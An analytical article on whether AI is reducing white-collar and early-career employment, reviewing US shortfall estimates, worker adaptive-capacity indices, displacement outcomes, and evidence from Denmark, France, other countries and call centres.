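White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The November 2026 report is by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers move into new careers. According to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of its backers sell AI.

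Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". Household surveys and payroll records also show that hiring has slowed more than layoffs have risen.

White-collar industries have lost about 2% of their jobs in three years, far less than manufacturing lost after 2000. By 2006 manufacturing had lost 18% of its jobs, although national unemployment averaged only 4.6% that year, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). But white-collar industries normally add jobs outside recessions. They gained 49,000 a month in the decade to April 2023 and have since lost an average of 19,000 a month.

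These figures group workers by industry rather than occupation. Axios counts everyone in finance, information, and professional and business services, about 34 million people or 22% of US employment. The Burning Glass count, at 31.9 million, seems slightly narrower. An accounts clerk at a hospital therefore belongs to "the rest of the economy", while a cleaner employed by an office-services contractor may count as white-collar. Comparisons by exposure score avoid this problem.

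### How the trend line sets the size of the shortfall

The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers also estimate that the economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. That path leads to about 33.4 million jobs today, compared with the actual 31.9 million. Employment was about 32.6 million in April 2023, so roughly 0.7 million of the shortfall is jobs lost since then and 0.8 million is growth that never happened. The 0.8 million figure depends entirely on the assumption that the earlier growth would have continued.

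In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, uses a different trend and finds a shortfall twice as large. The trend assumes constant percentage growth and is fitted to monthly data for 2015–2019, when employment in the three sectors grew by 1.9% a year. Employment in early 2026 was about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below that trend projected forward from December 2019.

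Levanon's figures imply the sectors had about 33.4 million jobs in December 2019 and 34.5 million in early 2026. The next table keeps both numbers and varies only the assumed growth rate.

| Assumed growth per year | Jobs expected in early 2026 (millions) | Shortfall (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.4 | None |
| 1.0% | 35.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.5% | 36.6 | 2.1 |
| 1.9% | 37.5 | 3.0 |

A rate of about 1.2% would produce a shortfall of 1.5 million. The longer period gives a slower trend because it includes the 2008–09 recession, when office employers cut many jobs. The longer period is probably the safer choice, since a trend fitted only to good years makes most later periods look weak.

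Both lines also assume that the supply of workers keeps growing as it used to. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, projects that the labour force will shrink by about 3.7% by 2032 at current immigration levels. If it does, employment in many industries will fall below its old trend with or without AI.

The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain some of the gap. Levanon doubts the pandemic-hiring explanation. The information sector, the closest to "tech", is short by 246,000 jobs, less than a tenth of the total. Professional and business services is short by about 2 million and finance by about 735,000, and Levanon argues that banks, insurers and consultancies never overhired.

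That is a fair answer to the claim that technology firms are just correcting a hiring boom, though many programmers work in professional services. It is a weaker answer to the claim that interest rates are responsible, because they affect banks and consultancies too. All three sectors ended up about 8% below trend. Levanon reads this as a sign of a broad productivity shock, but a trend line that was too steep for all three would produce much the same shortfall.

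The date of the turning point is also uncertain. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the peak in November 2022, five months before the date given in the later Axios article. ChatGPT was released that month, so no employer could yet have replaced staff with it.

The report's evidence on beginners is suggestive at best. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share barely changed. The 2021–2026 average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so some decline would not be surprising.

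### Clerks and professionals in the same average

Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose exposure score was zero. The exposed group earned 47% more, was far more likely to hold a graduate degree and included more women. Its share of white workers was 11 percentage points higher, and its share of Asian workers was nearly double.

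The 47% figure compares the two ends of the workforce and leaves out the 45% of workers in between, so it is not the gap between an exposed worker and a typical one. The exposed group is also very mixed. It includes computer programmers and financial analysts, but also customer service representatives and data entry keyers, whose pay and education are much closer to those of the unexposed group.

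Neither half of the exposed group has clearly fared worse so far. Unemployment risk after 2022 was above its pre-pandemic average in computing but not in office and administrative support, according to the national claims data. But the clearest sign of an AI effect on young workers in the ADP payroll records was in exposed jobs that few graduates hold. Goldman Sachs found in August 2026 that employment had fallen below its historical trend in call centres as well as in software publishing, management consulting and advertising, according to Benzinga's *Goldman Sachs Sounds New AI Jobs Alarm*.

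Forecasters expect clerks to lose more. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths, mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport. About 60% of the growing employment could be in the two highest-paid fifths, especially in health care, construction and management. The estimate covers every kind of automation and ranges from 6 million to 16 million, so it is more a scenario than a forecast.

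A model described in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* predicts that AI will lower relative demand for white-collar jobs as a whole over the next five to ten years. This would reverse a long period in which machines mostly hurt blue-collar workers. The two predictions are compatible if the white-collar losses fall mostly on office support, where pay is lower than in the professions.

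### Which exposed workers could adjust

Losing a job costs some people much more than others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, on how well the people in them could cope with a job loss. They call this adaptive capacity and measure it with four components:

- **Savings.** The median worker's wealth after subtracting home, business and vehicle equity and unsecured debt.
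- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local job density.** How many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation live, as a guide to how many other jobs are within reach.
- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

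The skills component is a weighted average across all possible destination occupations:

sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) / sum of (jobs × (1 + projected growth))

Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations, each with a million jobs. One is very similar to the clerk's current one (0.9) but will shrink by 10%, and the other is less similar (0.5) but will grow by 10%. The score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1) / 2.0, or 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 it would be without the growth adjustment.

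Manning and Aguirre then convert each component to standard deviations from the average, weight the four equally, and rank the results. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Marketing managers and web designers score 1.00 on this index, and financial analysts score 0.99. Professional and managerial workers average 0.73, compared with 0.36 for administrative support workers, who have the highest exposure of any major group.

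In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for Brookings, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in both the quarter most exposed to AI and the quarter with the least capacity to adapt to job loss. Women make up 86% of this group. All of its members work in just ten occupations, and nearly all work in the five largest.

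| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Customer service representatives rank second to programmers in recorded Claude use but are not among the ten. Receptionists, with a score of 0.30, narrowly miss the group.

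The total is sensitive to small changes in scores because a few big occupations sit close to the cut-off. If general office clerks scored 0.26 instead of 0.22, the group would shrink from 6.1 million to 3.6 million. Manning and Aguirre put the group at 3.3 million in a book-chapter version of the study, which covers 300 occupations. The group's make-up is more dependable than its size, since clerical and administrative workers dominate in both versions.

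Exposed workers score well on adaptive capacity mainly because they have savings and live in cities. Across occupations, exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings let people keep paying the rent during a longer job search. Most of the studies Manning and Aguirre review found that money has little or no effect on whether people get better-paid jobs. For many professionals, then, high adaptive capacity is partly the ability to go longer without work.

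Another weakness is that the skills component counts a possible move to another exposed job as much as a move to a safe one. A marketing manager's skills may transfer well to public relations and market research, but AI could reduce hiring in all three fields at once. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that today's transferable skills may stop being transferable if AI makes them redundant across many occupations.

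The index also counts youth as an advantage, but it measures how people cope after losing a job. The payroll evidence suggests that young workers have borne most of the decline in hiring, and many young people have not been hired in the first place.

The two groups also tend to live in different places. Exposed workers who would struggle after losing their jobs are most concentrated in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and governments employ many clerks. San Francisco (3.4%) and San Jose (2.9%) have smaller shares of these workers than the 3.9% average for metropolitan and smaller urban areas, yet unemployment claims from exposed workers rose most clearly in the Bay Area. The workers who have lost jobs so far are therefore mostly not those Manning and Aguirre expect to struggle.

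### What happens after a job loss

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs published the first estimates of how people who lost AI-exposed jobs have fared. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the analysis, in which the economist Pierfrancesco Mei studied more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The data come from the Displaced Worker Supplement, a CPS survey that asks people every two years about jobs they lost involuntarily in the previous three years.

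Mei defines "AI-displaced" workers as people who have lost a job in an AI-exposed occupation since 2025, whether or not AI caused the loss. A programmer whose employer went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI would count.

These workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Getting back to full-time work took about five weeks longer for workers aged 35 and over and three weeks longer for younger workers, who also held fewer temporary jobs in the meantime.

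Both main results need some caution. Exposed workers were slower to find jobs long before 2025. Ahn and Carollo's long-run job-finding rates imply an average search of 4.1 months for the most exposed group and 3.6 months for the least exposed, so up to half of the extra month could reflect this older difference. The one-year result comes from a survey in January 2026, when almost nobody who lost a job in 2025 had been out of work for a full year, so the estimate must rely on very few people or on extrapolation.

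Conditions have also worsened for laid-off workers in general. Among people who lost long-held full-time jobs in 2023–2025 and found full-time work again, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. By January 2026, 72.9% of workers aged 25 to 54 who had lost long-held jobs were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64.

Mei considers the damage similar in size to that from earlier waves of technology. In an earlier Goldman study, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their real earnings fell by over 3% more. The main reason was that they moved into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical and social skills. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers displaced by technology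 lost about half as much in earnings as others it displaced.

Professionals look better placed than clerks both in that history and on the adaptive-capacity index. But findings on education and job loss are mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced graduates lost 20% of their wages and high school dropouts lost 3%, because graduates lost more firm-specific skills. They also cite a Swedish study in which educated workers lost less. A laid-off financial analyst may well have more savings than a laid-off secretary and still take a larger pay cut.

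### Jobs with little exposure

If office work keeps shrinking, some of the people who leave it will have to take jobs that AI affects less. Yu identifies the largest group of such jobs by selecting occupations at or below the median on both GPT-4's beta and the Felten index, and above the median on the index of dull, dirty and dangerous conditions. The group covers 286 occupations and 41 million jobs, nearly a third of the employment studied, and includes construction labourers, heavy truck drivers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and housekeeping cleaners. The typical occupation in the group had a median wage of $45,720 in 2021.

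Conditions differ a good deal within the group. Construction labourers score 2.07 standard deviations above average on dirty conditions and 0.91 above on dangerous ones. Housekeeping cleaners score below average on both, but 1.18 above on dullness, which combines repetition with having little say over one's work. Of those two, having little say is more strongly linked to low exposure. Many office workers who moved into these jobs could therefore lose the freedom to set their own tasks and priorities, as well as having to do physical work.

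Not all occupations with low AI exposure have hard conditions and little security. Electricians, firefighters and some health technicians have low exposure and high adaptive capacity, but entering these occupations usually requires training and often a licence.

The Miami Herald reports that Goldman counts about 300,000 more job openings than in 2019 in health care, food preparation and maintenance, and about 450,000 fewer in the office categories most exposed to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman also compared 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. These totals suggest a net gain, but people who lost marketing or customer service jobs are unlikely to be the ones filling the construction jobs.

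There is little sign so far that displaced office workers are moving into low-exposure jobs. According to Lichtenberg's account of the October analysis, their next job tends to be exposed to AI as well. Eckhardt and Goldschlag likewise found that in early 2025 the share of exposed workers switching to less exposed occupations was still well below its 2018 level. This could mean that most still find work in their own field or that they can't get into another one, and these data don't distinguish between the two.

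New graduates may be changing sectors more than other workers. *Graduating into Disruption*, a September 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that employment of new graduates with the most exposed majors initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%. Part of the loss in earnings came from a shift into lower-paying sectors, though these may not be the least exposed ones. The result shows that people can keep working and still lose substantial earnings.

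Training requirements are probably the main obstacle to moving into a growing occupation. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Lowering these barriers could also hurt workers already in low-exposure jobs. For example, Manning and Aguirre suggest that if many displaced clerks moved into child care, child care workers could become more vulnerable even though AI does little of their work.

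Indeed Hiring Lab expects the worst labour shortages in the work that AI can help with least, while AI's effects fall almost entirely on well-paid office jobs. It estimates that this mismatch will raise the national unemployment rate. If workers don't move from office jobs into the jobs with shortages, both workers and employers suffer.

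## Evidence from other countries

Studies from other countries help with two problems in the American evidence. Most American studies rank occupations by exposure to AI without measuring who uses it, but Danish researchers asked workers whether they use chatbots and linked the answers to official pay records. Some rival explanations for the American findings also apply only in the United States, such as the 2022 change in how firms deduct research costs. If hiring of young people also weakened in exposed jobs in Europe, American tax law can't be the reason, but higher interest rates could be, because they rose there in 2022 too.

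### Chatbot users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers, journalists and teachers. Statistics Denmark sent their survey to 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 people answered each time. Because the agency knew who had received the invitations, the researchers could match every answer to monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation.

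By the end of 2024, 43% of workers in these occupations said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, another 21% said their employer allowed it, and about 6% said their employer banned it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had still used one at work, and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one at work, and 28% used one daily.

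Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to by their employers. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% for other users. It was just as large before ChatGPT's release, so chatbots did not cause it, and better-paid workers were more likely to start using them.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used a difference-in-differences comparison, with November 2022 as the base month. They also subtracted each group's earlier trend, because users' earnings had been growing slightly faster than other workers' before ChatGPT's release. Their estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after the release. A month-by-month version without the trend adjustment rules out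 effects above 3%.

The estimates stay close to zero for people who use chatbots every day, those who report saving more than an hour a day and those who started using them in the first year. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect, though the margins of error are wider for individual occupations. 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version, *Large Language Models*, gave a tighter bound of 1% on pay effects and reported that chatbots saved workers 3% of their time on average. The revision keeps the main conclusion but loosens the bound to 2%. With that bound, the study would have detected a pay increase equal to the full value of a 3% time saving, but could have missed one worth half as much.

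### What changed inside Danish workplaces

The new version has more on how work has changed. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Around 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% was fitting AI tools into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. A growing share of exposed workers in the American household survey also said that their duties had changed.

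Occupation was the only outcome in the pay records linked to chatbot use. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation rose more than non-users' did, by about 4% of a full-time job, which means that more users had recently switched occupations. The link was strongest among IT support staff and absent in occupations that require years of formal training, such as teaching and accountancy. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

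Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people into new occupations by giving them expertise they lack. They accept that newcomers may instead turn to chatbots because they are still learning the job. The 12 points are also a poor measure of how chatbots affected these workers, because people who move to a better-paid occupation usually gain with or without AI.

### Young workers and employers that adopted

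Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several of the 11 occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. The early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. This resembles the American payroll finding, and researchers can use the Danish data to check whether the employers that adopted chatbots were responsible.

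They don't seem to have been. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, the early-career share moved in line with the share at other workplaces, and the estimate rules out a difference of more than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, Humlum and Vestergaard calculate the most that this could have contributed to the national decline:

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

That is less than a quarter of the 0.6-point fall. Total hours, hiring and departures at these workplaces didn't change differently either.

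The Danish result conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's American study, in which junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms. But Hosseini and Lichtinger counted only the few firms that had advertised for someone to install generative AI, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard counted any Danish workplace whose staff said that the employer encouraged chatbots, which an employer can do at almost no cost. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements capture the use of ordinary tools such as chatbots. Their criticism is fair, but firms that recruit specialists may also be the ones that plan to reorganise junior work.

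### Problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters

Two accountants have the same exposure score even if only one of them uses AI. Researchers who observe use can compare the two directly, which rules out causes that affect all accountants equally, such as higher interest rates or a slump in demand for accounting. The American studies of exposure have struggled to rule out such causes. But comparisons by adoption also have problems, because firms choose whether to adopt, researchers measure adoption poorly, and the effects spill over to non-adopters (Chandar and Klein Teeselink 2026).

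The 9% pay gap existed before ChatGPT, which shows how misleading the first problem can be. Danish firms that encourage chatbot use also tend to be somewhat younger and more productive. But the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard observed explain only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation, so similar firms often made different choices. Unobserved differences, such as a manager's plans to expand, may still matter.

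Measurement is a bigger weakness for the workplace results. The survey asked workers, who may not know their employer's policy, although colleagues mostly gave the same answer. A more serious problem is that many workers in the comparison workplaces also used chatbots. If users saved 3% of their hours and every employer cut staff hours by the amount saved, hours would fall by about 2.3% where employers only encourage chatbot use and 76% of workers use them, and by about 1.2% where employers do nothing and 41% use them. That difference of about one percentage point is within the study's 2% margin. Users report larger savings where employers encourage them, so the real difference might be somewhat bigger. Still, the study is much better evidence against large job cuts by keen adopters than against small cuts spread across all employers.

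Spillovers can bias the comparison in either direction. If adopters grow by poaching staff from competitors, the gap between the two groups overstates the number of jobs created. If other firms stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt AI soon, both groups shrink and the comparison doesn't detect the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers are small, because in their model adopters can affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes first. They also found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all Danish hours and earnings. Their argument holds for competition between firms but not for hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, which they mention as a possible cause of the decline in early-career jobs.

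The Danish records also stop in December 2024, whereas the American payroll gap was still widening in June 2026. AI agents that can complete long tasks by themselves mostly arrived after the Danish data end.

### Young people's hiring in France

France has more recent figures. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compares hiring and departures in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It uses administrative records of workers' movements from January 2019 to March 2026 and a central bank survey on firms' use of AI.

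The French exposure score uses the list of occupations and skills kept by France Travail, the public employment service, so French jobs don't have to be matched to American ones. A language model rated how well AI could do each task, considering the expertise the task needs, whether someone has to be physically present and how much human contact it involves. The score therefore measures what AI could do, using a broader test than whether a chatbot could halve the time a task takes. Word-processing operators, translators, journalists and analysts who do economic or financial studies are among the most exposed.

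Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the results for people aged 21 to 29. The table shows the change between November 2022 and March 2026.

| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires on permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Endings of permanent contracts | −23% | −6% |

Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts in the occupations most exposed to AI. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

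These findings are compatible because fewer people are leaving as well. Suppose an occupation has 100 young permanent staff, and 30 join and 30 leave in a normal year. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, about 22 people join and 23 leave, so the group shrinks by only one or two a year. People already in the jobs are fairly safe, but there are far fewer openings for everyone else. American payroll records also show weaker hiring and fewer departures.

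The 28% fall in hires therefore can't be compared with the American 19%, which is a gap in the number of people employed. It is also hard to tell whether hiring or resignations fell first. If fewer people resign because they see few other jobs, employers have fewer posts to refill, and hiring falls further. A weak economy can start that cycle as easily as AI can, and employers also hired fewer young people into the least exposed occupations.

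Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, in which firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. However, an earlier study of French firms that adopted AI, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), found that employment and sales rose after adoption, with gains for uses such as computer security and losses for administrative processes. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the ranking of exposed jobs in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026), which reports that women hold 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France, compared with 49.5% of all employees' jobs.

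### Britain, Scandinavia and Canada

Klein Teeselink's 2025 study of the United Kingdom is closer to the American results. It found that firms whose staff were more exposed to AI cut employment relative to less exposed firms, mostly in junior positions. But it ranks firms by exposure rather than by AI use, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of other shocks to office-based firms. That matters in Britain, where the link between exposure and falling job advertisements mostly reversed when Henseke and colleagues controlled for remote work.

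In Sweden, employment in AI-exposed jobs is shifting away from young people and rising among older workers, according to Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026). The overall fall in job advertisements, however, is mainly due to a weaker economy.

An effect ought to appear early in Norway, because 35% of workers there used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15%. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes a study that compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used three methods and saw a slight tendency in the data, but no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable.

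AI use is similarly high in Canada. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) cites a Statistics Canada survey in which 35.9% of workers had used generative AI for work in the year to March 2026. The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services and 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. In November 2026 Statistics Canada reported little evidence that AI had caused the country's fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' report on the same study adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. In a general hiring slump, youth hiring falls in every kind of job, and some of that decline also appears in France's least exposed occupations.

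Young workers don't consistently fare worse in countries where AI use is high. AI is widely used at work in Norway and Canada with no clear effect on them, while hiring of young people in exposed jobs weakened in France, Sweden and Denmark. The strength of each economy and its protections against dismissal may matter as much as how widely AI is used.

### Exposure in richer and poorer countries

All of these are rich countries. Comparing them with poorer ones requires a measure of AI exposure that doesn't depend on American job descriptions. Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, built one in 2025. They started with a Polish database of 29,753 tasks, linked to the international classification of occupations. For a sample of 2,861 tasks, they asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate each one. Experts reviewed the answers, and the team then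 trained a model on them to score the remaining tasks.

Unlike the American beta score, the International Labour Organization (ILO) index draws on workers' own judgments and uses a classification that most countries use in their labour statistics.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, combined the ILO scores with employment figures for 141 countries. A country's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. For example, if office jobs score 0.45 and all other jobs score 0.15 in both of two countries, the one with 60% of its workers in office jobs scores 0.33 and the one with 10% scores 0.18.

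Luxembourg and Singapore have the highest AI exposure scores, at 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in scores between countries, and national income explains 77%. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

Luxembourg's exposure score is 2.6 times Burundi's, which probably understates the difference. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69% of Burundi's score, because the index gives their work some exposure. If they scored zero, as dishwashers do on beta, Burundi's score would drop to about 0.04. The method also gives each occupation the same score in every country, so a clerk who works on paper counts the same as one who works on a computer.

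The share of workers exposed to AI can also understate how much of a poor country's income is exposed. India's white-collar workers are 14% of the employed but earn 30% of all wages, so if AI reduced demand for them, the loss of income would be disproportionately large.

Women are more exposed to AI than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures for each sex, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. The pattern reverses where many women work in farming or household businesses.

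| Country | Women's exposure | Men's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Philippines | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Pakistan | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Murugan and colleagues checked their scores against AI companies' usage figures. A country that scores 0.10 higher typically has about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. This is weaker evidence for the scores than it seems, because richer countries would use more AI for many reasons, including better internet access and higher incomes.

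AI could also affect countries with low exposure scores through the money their migrants send home. Remittances from Russia are worth 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, and remittances to Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, mostly from the United States, are worth about a quarter of GDP. Murugan and colleagues raise these countries' exposure scores to account for this. The adjustment would be too large if it used the host country's average exposure, because many migrants do building, cleaning or farm work, which AI affects least.

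### Call centres

Call centres connect rich and poor countries more directly, because companies in rich countries often buy the work from poorer ones. They are among the workplaces most exposed to AI. In one large call centre, generative AI raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15%, with the biggest gains for the least experienced. If customers made the same number of calls, the centre would need about 13% fewer agent hours (1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.87).

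Murugan and colleagues warn that a gain of this size across the industry would disrupt countries such as India and the Philippines more than others, because so many people there work in call centres. Call-centre workers are probably still a small part of India's workforce, since all office and knowledge work makes up only 14% of employment there.

AI could increase or reduce jobs in these countries. A company in a rich country that handles simple calls with AI needs fewer agents abroad, but it may move its remaining calls to a cheaper country. In that case the Philippines could gain jobs for a while even if the number of call agents worldwide fell.

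The American studies also miss job losses among offshore workers. If a US bank installs a chatbot and cuts its contract with a call centre in Manila, the people who lose their jobs do not appear in American payroll records, unemployment claims or household surveys.
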